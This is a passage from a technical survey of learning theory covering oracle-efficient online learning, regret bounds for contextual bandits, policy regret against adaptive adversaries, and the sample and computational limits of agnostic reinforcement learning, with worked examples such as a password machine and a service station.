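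The lower bound comes from a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. The $N$ experts are the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner has a number, and every corner except the one with the highest number has a neighbour with a higher number. The task is to find out whether the highest number is even or odd. Even a randomised search has to look at $\sqrt{N}$ corners, up to logarithmic factors.

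Hazan and Koren turn this into a game in which two players each pick a corner and the higher number wins. If both pick the top corner, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether that corner's number is even or odd. Against any mixture of lower corners, the highest neighbour of those corners is a best reply because it beats them all. The oracle can therefore answer by looking only at neighbours of corners the learner has already named, so each call takes the learner one step up. Two low-regret learners that play against each other approximate the value of the game, which reveals whether the top number is even or odd. If they were much faster than $\sqrt{N}$, they would solve Aldous's problem faster than is possible.

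The algorithm that matches this limit focuses on leaders, the experts that have been best at some point so far. It first draws about $2\sqrt{N}\ln T$ experts at random. With high probability, one of them is among the last $\sqrt{N}$ experts ever to lead. Until that expert leads for the last time, the learner competes with the random sample. After that, at most $\sqrt{N}$ different leaders can still appear, and a second procedure tracks them. Since the learner doesn't know when this change happens, a small multiplicative-weights algorithm chooses between the two procedures.

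The limit also holds if the experts are points in a $d$-dimensional cube and nearby points have similar losses. Hazan and Koren show that without convexity the running time still grows roughly as $2^{d/2}$.

### Noise that the oracle can handle

Dudík and colleagues set out conditions under which a learner can avoid the square-root limit. They draw a small number $m$ of random numbers and use a table with one row per expert and $m$ columns. An expert's noise is the sum of the $m$ random numbers, each multiplied by the entry in that expert's row. The table needs two properties:

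- Any two rows differ, and two entries in the same column are either equal or at least $\delta$ apart. This keeps the choice stable from round to round.
- Each column is, up to scaling, the experts' expected reward against some short list of adversary moves. The learner can then produce the noise by adding fake rounds and never has to write the table down.

The second property is harder to satisfy. *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) numbers the experts and uses the binary digits of each number as that expert's row. The rows are then all different, and 1,000 columns are enough for $2^{1000}$ experts. But in general no fake data produces this noise, so the oracle can't be used.

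Both properties hold if there are $m$ adversary moves such that any two experts earn different rewards on at least one of them. If unequal rewards differ by at least $\delta$, the regret is of order $m\sqrt{T}/\delta$, with one oracle call per round. Dudík and colleagues apply their method to auctions in which the seller sets a minimum price for each bidder. There are exponentially many combinations of prices, but made-up bids can generate noise that depends on the binary digits of each price.

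Syrgkanis and colleagues call a set of contexts a separator if any two policies choose differently in at least one of them. Take rules of the form "yes if feature 3 or feature 7 is present", with 100 possible features. There are $2^{100}$ such rules, but 100 contexts, each with a different single feature, are enough to tell them apart. With a separator of $d$ contexts and full feedback, the regret is of order $d^{3/4}\sqrt{KT\log N}$. For these rules, that is about 3.7 million over 100 million rounds, ignoring constants. This is about 45 times the bound for multiplicative weights, but less than 4 percent of the rounds. The learner must be given the separator before it starts.

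Knowing the contexts in advance is also enough. Suppose the post office photographs all of tomorrow's envelopes tonight, but doesn't know the order in which they will reach the sorter. The learner can use the photographs for its fake rounds. Policies that agree on all of them will behave identically tomorrow, so it doesn't matter that they get the same noise. With $d$ different contexts the regret is of order $d^{1/4}\sqrt{T\log N}$, or $T^{3/4}\sqrt{\log N}$ if no context repeats.

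### Smoothed adversaries

An adversary does the most damage when it can choose each context precisely, as in the earlier example of thresholds, but noise makes such precision rare in real environments. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, therefore consider smoothed adversaries. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution based on everything that has happened so far, and the context is drawn at random from it. The distribution's density can be at most $1/\sigma$ times that of the uniform distribution.

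With $\sigma = 0.01$, the adversary must spread its numbers over at least 1 percent of the range. Once the learner has narrowed the threshold down to an interval covering 0.01 percent of the range, each number has at most a 1 percent chance of falling inside it.

Smoothness makes the future partly predictable. With high probability, all $T$ contexts that a smoothed adversary produces can be regarded as part of a set of roughly $T/\sigma$ uniformly random ones. The learner can generate random contexts itself, label them at random, and use them as fake rounds in place of the unknown future. For yes-or-no rules from a class of VC dimension $d$, it needs one oracle call per round, and its regret is at most about

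$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\sigma^{-1/2}}$$

A learner with unlimited time achieves regret of about $\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln(1/\sigma)}$. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 3 for $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ and about 190 for $\sigma = 10^{-12}$. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that part of this gap is unavoidable for fast learners, because any learner whose running time is well below $\sqrt{d/\sigma}$ has regret at least of order $\sqrt{T\sqrt{d/\sigma}}$.

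An adversary that can pick any single context out of $2^n$ has $\sigma = 2^{-n}$, so the regret bound contains the factor $2^{n/4}$. The guarantee weakens gradually as the adversary becomes more precise, and is useless against one that controls every bit of a long context.

### The number of calls

Counting a call as a single step makes sense only if the learner doesn't need too many calls. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) study how the number of calls trades off against regret when an adversary freely chooses both the contexts and the yes-or-no labels. Their learner uses an oracle that only decides whether some member of the class fits a labelled data set perfectly.

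In each round, the learner keeps a list of label sequences that the class could have produced on the contexts so far. It extends each sequence by "yes" and by "no", uses the oracle to check which extensions are still possible, and discards the rest. It also discards sequences on which a simpler learner, built for data without errors, would have made more mistakes than its guarantee allows. It then predicts by running multiplicative weights on the surviving sequences. For VC dimension $d$, at most about $t^d$ sequences survive after $t$ rounds, so the learner makes on the order of $T^{d+1}$ oracle calls over $T$ rounds. In earlier methods, the exponent grew exponentially with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some member of the class is always right.

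For a class of VC dimension 1, this means about $10^{12}$ calls over a million rounds. A learner needs only $10^9$ calls if its regret is allowed to grow as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. The regret still depends on the Littlestone dimension $D$, however, and for some classes no number of oracle calls brings it below the order of $\sqrt{T \cdot 2^{D}}$.

Attias and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learners that make few calls. If a learner makes at most $Q$ calls, even to an oracle that returns the best function, then for some class of Littlestone dimension 1 its regret is at least

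$$\frac{T}{2(Q+1)} - \frac{Q}{2}$$

Each function in this class outputs "yes" on one block of points and "no" everywhere else, and the learner doesn't know where the blocks lie. The adversary presents points from two new blocks, labeling one block "yes" and the other "no". Without calling the oracle, the learner can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. After every round in which the learner calls the oracle, the adversary switches to two new blocks. $Q$ calls therefore create at most $Q + 1$ phases. The function that matches the "yes" block in the phase with the most "yes" labels gets at least $1/(Q+1)$ of all the "yes" labels right.

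Over a million rounds, a learner that makes ten oracle calls has regret of at least 45,000, and one that makes a hundred has at least 4,900. The bound reaches zero at about a thousand calls, which is $\sqrt{T}$. The number of calls a learner needs for regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is somewhere between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{d+1}$, but nobody knows where.

### Rates for contextual bandits

With bandit feedback the learner must also explore, and for a long time this left oracle-efficient learners with a worse regret exponent, $2/3$. This exponent arises if the learner tries a random action in a share $\gamma$ of the $T$ rounds and learns only from those. Exploration adds about $\gamma T$ to the regret. With $\gamma T$ useful observations, the policy it follows in the other rounds is worse than the best one by about $1/\sqrt{\gamma T}$ per round, which adds about $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$ in total. The two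 terms are equal at $\gamma = T^{-1/3}$, where both are $T^{2/3}$.

Langford and Zhang reached this exponent in 2007 for contexts and losses drawn independently from one distribution. Agarwal and colleagues improved the bound to the optimal $\sqrt{T}$ in 2014. For adversarial losses, Syrgkanis and colleagues obtained the first results in 2016, for contexts known in advance and for small separators. The same year, Rakhlin and Sridharan considered a hybrid case, in which the contexts are independent draws but an adversary sets the losses, and the learner can draw extra contexts for its fake rounds. Syrgkanis, Luo and others then improved the dependence on $T$, and Banihashem and others improved the dependence on $K$ in 2023. Wu and colleagues (2024) removed the need for extra contexts, but with a worse exponent. The table leaves out constants.

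| Result | Contexts | Losses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford and Zhang, 2007 | Independent draws | Independent draws | Order $T^{2/3}$ in $T$ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2014 | Independent draws | Independent draws | Order $\sqrt{T}$ in $T$ |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2016 | Known in advance | Adversarial | $T^{3/4}\sqrt{K\log N}$ |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2016 | Any, with a separator of size $d$ | Adversarial | $T^{2/3}d^{3/4}K\sqrt{\log N}$ |
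| Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016 | Independent draws, extra samples | Adversarial | $T^{3/4}K^{1/2}(\log N)^{1/4}$ |
| Syrgkanis, Luo and others, 2016 | Independent draws, extra samples | Adversarial | $(KT)^{2/3}(\log N)^{1/3}$ |
| Banihashem and others, 2023 | Independent draws, extra samples | Adversarial | $T^{2/3}(K\log N)^{1/3}$ |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Independent draws | Adversarial | About $\left(K^{2/3}(\log N)^{1/3} + K\right)T^{4/5}$ |
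| Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026 | Independent draws | Adversarial | $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}(\log N)^{1/3}(\log T)^{4/3}$ |
| Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026 | Independent draws, extra samples | Adversarial, fixed before play | $\sqrt{KT\log(2N)}\,\log(2KT)$ |

Buzaglo and Hazan's algorithm is the simplest of the recent ones. For yes-or-no predictions with full feedback, each round it draws a new normally distributed random number for every past context, multiplies each by $4\sqrt{\ln T}$, and calls the oracle once. Because it reuses contexts it has already seen, it doesn't need access to their distribution. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}\,\log^2 T$, even if the adversary sets each round's losses after seeing the context and the full history.

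For bandits, Buzaglo and Hazan add random exploration, and the logarithmic factors then have a large effect. Under their formula, with two actions and $N = 2^{1000}$, the learner explores in 80 percent of the rounds when $T = 10^9$ and still in 12 percent when $T = 10^{12}$. If we ignore the unknown constant, the regret bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 440 million rounds.

Banihashem and Hajiaghayi get rid of the exponent $2/3$. Like Exp4, their learner learns from every round by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the action it took. This makes the noise harder to design. If the learner rarely takes an action, the estimated loss of that action can be huge, and the noise has to be large enough to hide it. In each round, the learner works as follows:

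1. It chooses a noise scale for every context and action, by minimising a convex function of its past observations. The scales range from 1 up to the largest possible estimated loss.
2. It draws a random pool of extra contexts and gives each action in them Laplace noise, multiplied by its scale.
3. It works out how likely the best perturbed policy is to choose each action in the current context, averaged over the pool and the noise.
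4. It draws an action with nearly these probabilities and records the estimated loss.

For two actions, a million rounds and $N = 2^{1000}$, the pool has about 1,200 contexts on average. The table of scales can be very large, but the learner stores only the random draws that determine it and computes entries as needed. An oracle that returns only values is enough to run the learner, and the number of calls is polynomial in $T$, $K$ and $\log(2N)$.

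The rate matches the best possible one up to logarithms, but the logarithm matters at realistic horizons. Again for two actions and $N = 2^{1000}$, and with all constants set to 1:

| Horizon $T$ | 2023 bound, $T^{2/3}(K\log N)^{1/3}$ | New bound, $\sqrt{KT\log(2N)}\,\log(2KT)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 110,000 | 570,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | $1.1 \times 10^9$ | $1.1 \times 10^9$ |
| $10^{18}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ |

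The new bound becomes the smaller of the two after about 800 billion rounds, or 25,000 years for a sorter that handles one letter per second. Depending on the true constants, this could happen much earlier or much later.

### The problem the oracle has to solve

For some classes, the oracle is an ordinary algorithm. Suppose that in every round a learner chooses a route through a network of one-way streets without loops, and an adversary sets the delays. A network with thirty successive forks has about a billion routes, but a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best one for any record of delays, even when noise makes some of them negative. Syrgkanis and colleagues point out that the learner then achieves low regret in polynomial time with no unproved assumption.

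If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can serve as the oracle for the class of all small, fast programs. Let this class contain every program of at most $\ell$ bits that answers within a fixed polynomial number of steps. Its regret bounds are excellent, because $\log N$ is only about $0.7\,\ell$, but the oracle has to find the program that best fits a given data set. If a polynomial-time algorithm could do this, Buzaglo and Hazan's learner would run in polynomial time and have regret of about $\sqrt{T\ell}$, up to logarithms, on random contexts. But for large enough $\ell$ the class includes pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict on random contexts if one-way functions exist.

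Noisy parities are a narrower example. The $n$ contexts that have exactly one 1 form a separator, because a parity's answers to them are the bits of its key. With an oracle, the learner of Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore has low regret against all $2^n$ parities, even if an adversary picks the labels. But the oracle would have to find the parity that agrees best with noisy labels, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that.

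In practice, a heuristic such as neural-network training replaces the oracle, and it rarely finds the exact optimum. Dudík and colleagues show that if each call returns an expert whose total reward on the perturbed record is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the regret grows by at most about $\epsilon T$, where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall over the whole record, not per round. After a million rounds, a policy that is worse than the best one by 0.001 per round has a shortfall of 1,000. The bound is then far larger than the number of rounds, so the theorem no longer guarantees good performance, though the heuristic may still do well.

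## Can a reinforcement learner compete with a class of policies at all?

The learners in the previous section record contexts and costs, and the optimization oracle can use this record to compute how well any policy in the class would have done. This works because the contexts would have been the same whichever policy had chosen the actions. In reinforcement learning, the contexts depend on the actions, so a record made by one policy may contain almost no information about how another would have done.

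### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Let $h_t$ be the learner's history before round $t$, $a_t$ its action, and $r_t(h, a)$ the reward for action $a$ after history $h$. Ordinary regret places each rival policy in the learner's own history, round by round:

$$R_T^{\text{ord}} = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(h_t, \pi(h_t))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(h_t, a_t)\right]$$

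Policy regret scores the rival on the history $h_t^\pi$ that it would have produced itself from the first round:

$$R_T^{\text{pol}} = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(h_t^{\pi}, \pi(h_t^{\pi}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(h_t, a_t)\right]$$

Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal if earlier actions have no effect on later rewards. Otherwise, ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the rival chooses its own actions but the environment responds to the learner's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret for this reason in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They point out that a learner can get low ordinary regret by lowering its rivals' rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action makes every action earn 0 in the next round. A learner that always takes that action earns nothing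 after the first round, but its ordinary regret is at most 1, because no rival could have earned anything after the first round of that history either.

Arora and colleagues prove that if the adversary's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret, even compared with policies that always take the same action. Suppose there are two actions. The learner must choose one of them in the first round with probability at least 1/2. The adversary lets both actions earn 1 in every round, unless the learner starts with that action, in which case both earn 0 from the second round onwards. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, since both actions earn the same in each round. Its expected policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$, because always playing the other action would have earned $T$.

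The result changes if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions. The learner of Arora and colleagues divides the rounds into batches of length $\tau$, repeats one action throughout each batch, and passes the average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch had been a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary has forgotten everything before it, and the rewards are those that constant play would have earned. If the bandit algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

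$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

When $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt{J}$, batches of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds give policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a million rounds, $m = 1$ and batches of 100, the first term is about 31,000. This uses the bound for Exp3, which is related to Exp4 but competes with the best single action. The other two terms add about 10,000, so the policy regret is at most about 41,000, or about 4 percent of the number of rounds.

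*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers games with changing states, in which the opponent responds to the learner's choice of policy. In these games, achieving low policy regret can take far too many rounds if the learner's policy set is exponentially large, even when the opponent has bounded memory and a fixed way of responding. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also uses policy regret for such opponents, and values each rival policy as if the opponent had already settled into its response to that policy.

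### A password of thirty digits

Competing with a large set of policies is hard even without an opponent. Consider a machine that accepts a binary digit at each step in an episode of $H$ actions, gives a reward of 1 if the digits match its hidden password and 0 otherwise, and then starts again. The learner sees only the rewards. The machine has bounded memory, so the batching method above has low policy regret against the sequences 000… and 111…, but the password is unlikely to be either of these.

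Suppose the comparison class contains all $2^H$ fixed action sequences, called open-loop policies because they ignore what the agent observes. For $H = 30$ there are about 1.07 billion, but $\ln N$ is only 20.8. In a contextual bandit with two actions and this many policies, the average regret of Exp4 falls below 0.1 after about 8,300 rounds. With the password machine, a failed attempt rules out only one sequence. If all passwords are equally likely, a learner's expected total reward over a million episodes is at most 466, whereas the policy with the right password collects a million. To be certain of finding that policy, the learner needs about $2^{30}$ episodes.

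The dependence on $\log N$ is lost because actions come in long sequences. In a contextual bandit, one random choice between two actions gives information about every policy that would have made the same choice, often half the class. A random sequence of 30 binary digits tests only about one policy in a billion. More computing power doesn't help, since trying the sequences in order takes hardly any computation. For the pseudorandom functions discussed earlier, by contrast, tens of thousands of observations were enough and only the computation was infeasible.

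Ordinary regret does not measure this difficulty. If the password starts with 1, a learner that always enters 000… has zero ordinary regret, because once the first 29 digits include a mistake, neither choice of the last digit earns a reward. The difficulty would vanish if the machine beeped at the first wrong digit. Each failed attempt would then reveal another digit, and the learner would need at most 31 episodes.

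Kosoy calls such environments password guessing games and uses them to rule out a regret bound one might hope for. The bound would grow more slowly than $T$ and polynomially with both the length $K$ of the environment's shortest description and its diameter, roughly the time it takes to get from any state to any other. The password machine takes little more than $H$ bits to describe, and a new attempt takes only $H$ steps. No mistake is permanent, so excluding environments with traps doesn't exclude these machines. A bound that covers all of them needs a factor of about $2^K$.

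### When the class is simple enough

In agnostic reinforcement learning, the benchmark is the best policy in a given class, which need not be optimal for the environment. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study this setting for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode has $H$ steps and a total reward of at most 1. They ask how many episodes the learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in the class.

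Suppose $C/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in the class, and a learner explores for that long and then keeps the policy it found. With $\epsilon = (C/T)^{1/3}$, its regret over $T$ episodes is at most $2C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. Random exploration in contextual bandits gives the same exponent of $2/3$.

For the hardest classes, the learner needs at least on the order of $\min\{A^H, N, SA\}/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions and $S$ the number of states. A simple method nearly achieves each of the three values. The learner can play random actions and evaluate each policy on the episodes that match its choices ($A^H$), try the $N$ policies one by one ($N$), or study each state-action pair separately ($SA$).

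Some large classes are much easier to compete with. Suppose a city has a million junctions, and each trip a driver makes passes 30 of them, none twice. Each policy in the class turns at one particular junction and drives straight on at all others. There are a million policies, but every trip is either straight throughout or turns once, at one of its 30 junctions. The driver can therefore learn about all the policies from 31 test policies, such as "turn at the twelfth junction, whichever it is", and the number of trips needed doesn't grow with the size of the city.

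Jia and colleagues measure this with the spanning capacity of a policy class, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach between them at a single step of any deterministic environment.

| Comparison class | Spanning capacity | With two actions and $H = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any class in a contextual bandit ($H = 1$) | At most $A$ | 2 (with $H = 1$) |
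| Turn at one junction only | $H + 1$ | 31 |
| Turn at up to three junctions | Order $H^3$ | 4,526 |
| All open-loop sequences | $A^H$ | 1.07 billion |

The learner needs at least about this many samples, because the only reward could be at any one of these pairs and each episode visits just one pair at that step.

A program of $\ell$ bits can store a password of $\ell - c$ binary digits, where $c$ is the length of the instructions for playing it back. The class of all fast programs of at most $\ell$ bits therefore has a spanning capacity of at least $2^{\ell-c}$ once episodes are long enough. In the worst environment, a learner can do little better than test the programs one after another. By contrast, Exp4 needed a number of rounds proportional to $\ell$ for contextual bandits.

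### Simulators and resets

The learner may have a simulator that returns a next state and reward for any state and action it asks about. With one, Jia and colleagues show, the spanning capacity $\mathfrak{C}$ is the right measure for every class. The number of samples needed is at least of order $\mathfrak{C}/\epsilon^2$ and at most of order $(H\mathfrak{C}/\epsilon^2)\log N$, leaving out the dependence on the permitted probability of failure. The method that achieves this builds trees:

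1. Draw a starting state.
2. For every action that some policy in the class would take there, simulate the action once and store the result.
3. Do the same from each new state until the tree is $H$ steps deep.

Every policy follows one path through the tree, and the rewards on that path are a fair sample of its performance. A tree has at most $H\mathfrak{C}$ branches, and a number of trees proportional to $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ is enough to evaluate all the policies.

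Without a simulator, the number of episodes a learner needs can grow faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity and $H$, so a small spanning capacity is not enough for efficient learning. Jia and colleagues show this with an environment of $2^{2H}$ combination locks, each of which gives a higher expected reward only after the right sequence of actions. Each episode starts at a random lock. For $H = 30$ there are about $10^{18}$ locks, so the learner almost never encounters the same one twice, whereas with a simulator it could keep returning to one.

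Jia and colleagues also give a condition, the sunflower property, under which learning works without a simulator. It requires a small core of policies such that each policy in the class behaves like some core policy except in episodes that pass through a few special states of its own. The learner collects data with the core policies. If a policy rarely reaches its special states, the learner can ignore them. Otherwise it studies them individually, since there are few. If the spanning capacity is also small, the number of episodes needed is polynomial. Neither property is enough by itself, and nobody has found a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

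The spanning capacity describes the worst environment, and an actual environment may be easier. Jia and colleagues left open whether a learner with a simulator could benefit from this. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in general it can't. In their example, some distribution over states gives every state at least half the probability that any policy in the class gives it. A learner that knew this distribution could sample all the important states from it, but the learner doesn't know it. The learner sees only images, which are good if all actions so far were right and bad otherwise. At each step there are $2^{H}$ good images and $2^{2H}$ bad ones. A random image is good with probability about $2^{-H}$, so the simulator hardly ever gives useful information. The resulting exponential lower bound applies to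 deterministic algorithms that must return a policy from the class.

A learner can also be given a reset distribution, which lets it start episodes in the middle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this is not enough on its own either. Their distribution starts in a good situation with probability 1/4, in a bad one with probability 1/2, and in a distractor with probability 1/4. A distractor's last reward is the reverse of the good situation's, and a bad situation gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The right sequence therefore earns $\frac14 \cdot 1 + \frac14 \cdot 0 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = \frac12$ on average. Every other sequence also earns 1/2 on average, so the learner can't tell from the rewards which one is right.

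The two kinds of help work together if the environment has few underlying situations, however many images each one produces, and the reset distribution covers the states well. The learner starts near the end of an episode, returns to the same image repeatedly, and tries each action until it can identify the situation from the rewards. It then works backwards one step at a time to build a small table that predicts the value of every policy in the class to within $\epsilon$. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of situations, $A$, $H$, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log N$, so the dependence on the size of the class is again logarithmic. The result bounds only the number of samples, and computing time may still be an obstacle. The learner must also be able to return to earlier states, which is possible in a video game or a robot simulator but not for an agent that acts in the world.

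Another option is to assume that the learner can reach a good policy by small improvements. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) does this for convex classes, in which any mixture of two policies is also in the class. Under its condition, variational gradient dominance, a policy much worse than the best in the class can, roughly, be improved noticeably by a small step towards some other policy in the class. The paper derives sample bounds for three learning algorithms without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy. The password machine violates the condition badly. A policy that enters random digits could gain almost 1 per episode, but its reward at first rises at a rate of only $30 \cdot 2^{-30}$, about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, as it moves towards the right sequence.

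### An agent that keeps a summary of its history

The results so far restrict the comparison class or give the learner extra access to its environment. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) instead accept a permanent loss that depends on how well the agent summarises its history. Their agent has a single stream of actions and observations, without episodes or resets, and the environment can be arbitrarily complex. After each step, a fixed rule computes a new summary from the old one, the action and the observation. The summary, or agent state, takes one of $S$ values.

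The agent uses a form of Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each agent state and action, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates start high, and rarely tried actions get a bonus, so the agent explores without choosing actions at random. It discounts future rewards, but its planning horizon grows with time $t$ as $t^{1/5}$. Each step takes little computation, because the agent only reads and updates a table.

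Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a service station. A customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes in each step with probability 1/2. Customers come less often if any of the last dozen had to wait. Always serving fast earns \$0.50 per step, whereas always serving slowly earns about \$0.09. An agent that tries fast service only occasionally sees its cost but almost never the extra customers it brings. If the station serves fast 10 percent of the time, each customer is finished in one step with probability 0.55, so the probability that twelve in a row are is $0.55^{12}$, less than one in a thousand. Two simpler agents therefore never give up slow service. In simulation, the optimistic agent learned that fast service brings in more customers, although its summary recorded only whether a customer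 was present.

One of the two quantities in the regret bound is a policy's averaging time $\tau_\pi$, which measures how long it takes to judge the policy by its results. It is the smallest $\tau$ such that, from any history and for any $n$, the policy's expected average reward over the next $n$ steps is within $\tau/n$ of its long-run average $\lambda_\pi$. For example, if a policy earns 1 per step but after some histories must first spend 100 steps earning nothing, its averaging time is 100. Averaging time counts steps of experience, not computing time. A policy that can fall into a trap from which its average never recovers has no finite averaging time, so the bound doesn't cover it.

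The distortion measures what the summary leaves out. Take two histories with the same summary, and compare how much reward an ideal agent could still collect after each of them if it began with the same action. For planning horizon $\tau$, the distortion is the largest such difference over all pairs of histories, with future rewards discounted by a factor of $1 - 1/\tau$ per step. Let $\overline{\Delta}_\tau$ be the largest distortion over all horizons of at least $\tau$. Dividing the regret bound of Dong and colleagues by $T$ shows how far the agent's average reward over $T$ steps can fall below $\lambda_\pi$. For every policy $\pi$, the gap is at most

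$$3\,\overline{\Delta}_{\tau_\pi} + \frac{5\tau_\pi + 120\sqrt{SA\log(2T^2)}}{T^{1/5}} + \frac{18\log T + 54SA}{T^{4/5}} + \frac{2\tau_\pi^5}{T}$$

The agent's long-run average reward per step is therefore at most $3\overline{\Delta}_{\tau_\pi}$ below that of $\pi$, whatever $\pi$ computes. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy that chooses its actions from the summary alone. It falls short of the best possible average by at most $\overline{\Delta}_{\tau_{\tilde\pi}}$, so the agent falls short by at most $4\overline{\Delta}_{\tau_{\tilde\pi}}$. In some environments even $\tilde\pi$ falls short by $\overline{\Delta}_{\tau_{\tilde\pi}}$, so any agent restricted to such policies loses at least a quarter of the $4\overline{\Delta}_{\tau_{\tilde\pi}}$ bound there. Some older methods, which compute a policy for a known environment, can lose $\tau_{\tilde\pi}$ times the distortion. With a distortion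 of 0.01 and an averaging time of 50, they can lose 0.5 per step, while the agent loses at most 0.04.

The number of environment states does not appear in the bound. The time the agent needs to come within $3\overline{\Delta}_\tau + \epsilon$ of every policy with averaging time at most $\tau$ is $\tau^5$ times a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $1/\epsilon$. The agent therefore catches up with policies that take longer and longer to evaluate, but doubling the averaging time multiplies the required time by 32. With two agent states, two actions and no distortion, the bound stays above 1, the highest reward possible in a step, for about $5 \times 10^{16}$ steps, and guarantees nothing until then. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be very weak. In their simulation, the version of the agent covered by the theorem improved very slowly, and the good results came from smoother schedules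 for which they proved nothing. They suspect that a better agent could reduce the $\tau^5$ to $\tau^3$. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) uses the same averaging time in regret bounds for another algorithm that groups similar states.

The distortion term can also make the guarantee empty. At the service station, two histories with a customer present have the same summary even if the reputation is perfect in one and ruined in the other. Rebuilding a ruined reputation takes about 120 steps and costs roughly \$50 in lost profit, so for long planning horizons the distortion is around 50, even though no step earns more than \$1. The agent did well there, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would.

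For the password machine, a summary that records only the position within the sequence takes about 30 values, but it has the same value for right and wrong beginnings. The agent is one step from the reward after 29 right digits, but has to start over after a wrong one. If the machine gives a reward of 1 per step once it is open, the distortion is about 30 and the bound is again vacuous. A summary that records all the digits entered so far has no distortion but takes more than a billion values.

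Some environments allow a small summary without distortion. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which an agent that acts only on its summary can do as well as any policy that remembers the whole history. One example is a cart that balances a pole, where the agent observes only velocities. If it knows the starting positions and the measurements are exact, it can add up the velocities to track the current positions, and needs no other memory. The theorem of Dong and colleagues assumes the rule for computing the summary is given, whereas MuZero, an agent known for playing chess and Go, learns its rule from experience.

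## Where is efficient reinforcement learning impossible although the data suffice?

A learner facing the password machine lacks data. Other decision processes have a computational-statistical gap, so what the learner lacks is computing time.

### Processes that a fast learner can handle

The easiest case is a Markov decision process small enough to write down as a table, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. An agent that knows the process can plan backwards from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest reward. At each earlier step, the value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. This method, value iteration, takes about $HS^2A$ operations. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 30 steps, that is 300 million operations, which takes a computer less than a second. Moitra's *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable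 Oracles?* lists it alongside policy iteration and linear programming. A learner that doesn't know the process can estimate it from counts, add a bonus for rarely tried actions, and plan again after each episode. Its regret is then at most a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$ times $\sqrt{T}$, so it is an efficient low-regret learner if the number of states counts towards the problem size.

A black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels has $2^{1000}$ possible values, so an agent that sees images needs something more compact than a table. One possibility is a linear model of the dynamics. Each state $x$ and action $a$ has $d$ known features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, and the probability of the next state $x'$ is

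$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x,a)\,\mu_i(x')$$

where the functions $\mu_i$ are unknown. For any function $V$ that assigns values to states, the expected value of the next state is then

$$\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,V(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x,a)\,w_i \quad \text{with} \quad w_i = \sum_{x'} \mu_i(x')\,V(x')$$

The learner can plan backwards by using least squares to fit the $d$ numbers $w_i$ at each step, without ever estimating the $\mu_i$. In 2020 Jin and colleagues showed that such a learner, with a suitable exploration bonus, has regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ counts individual steps. Its running time is polynomial in $d$, $A$, $H$ and $T$, and does not depend on the number of states.

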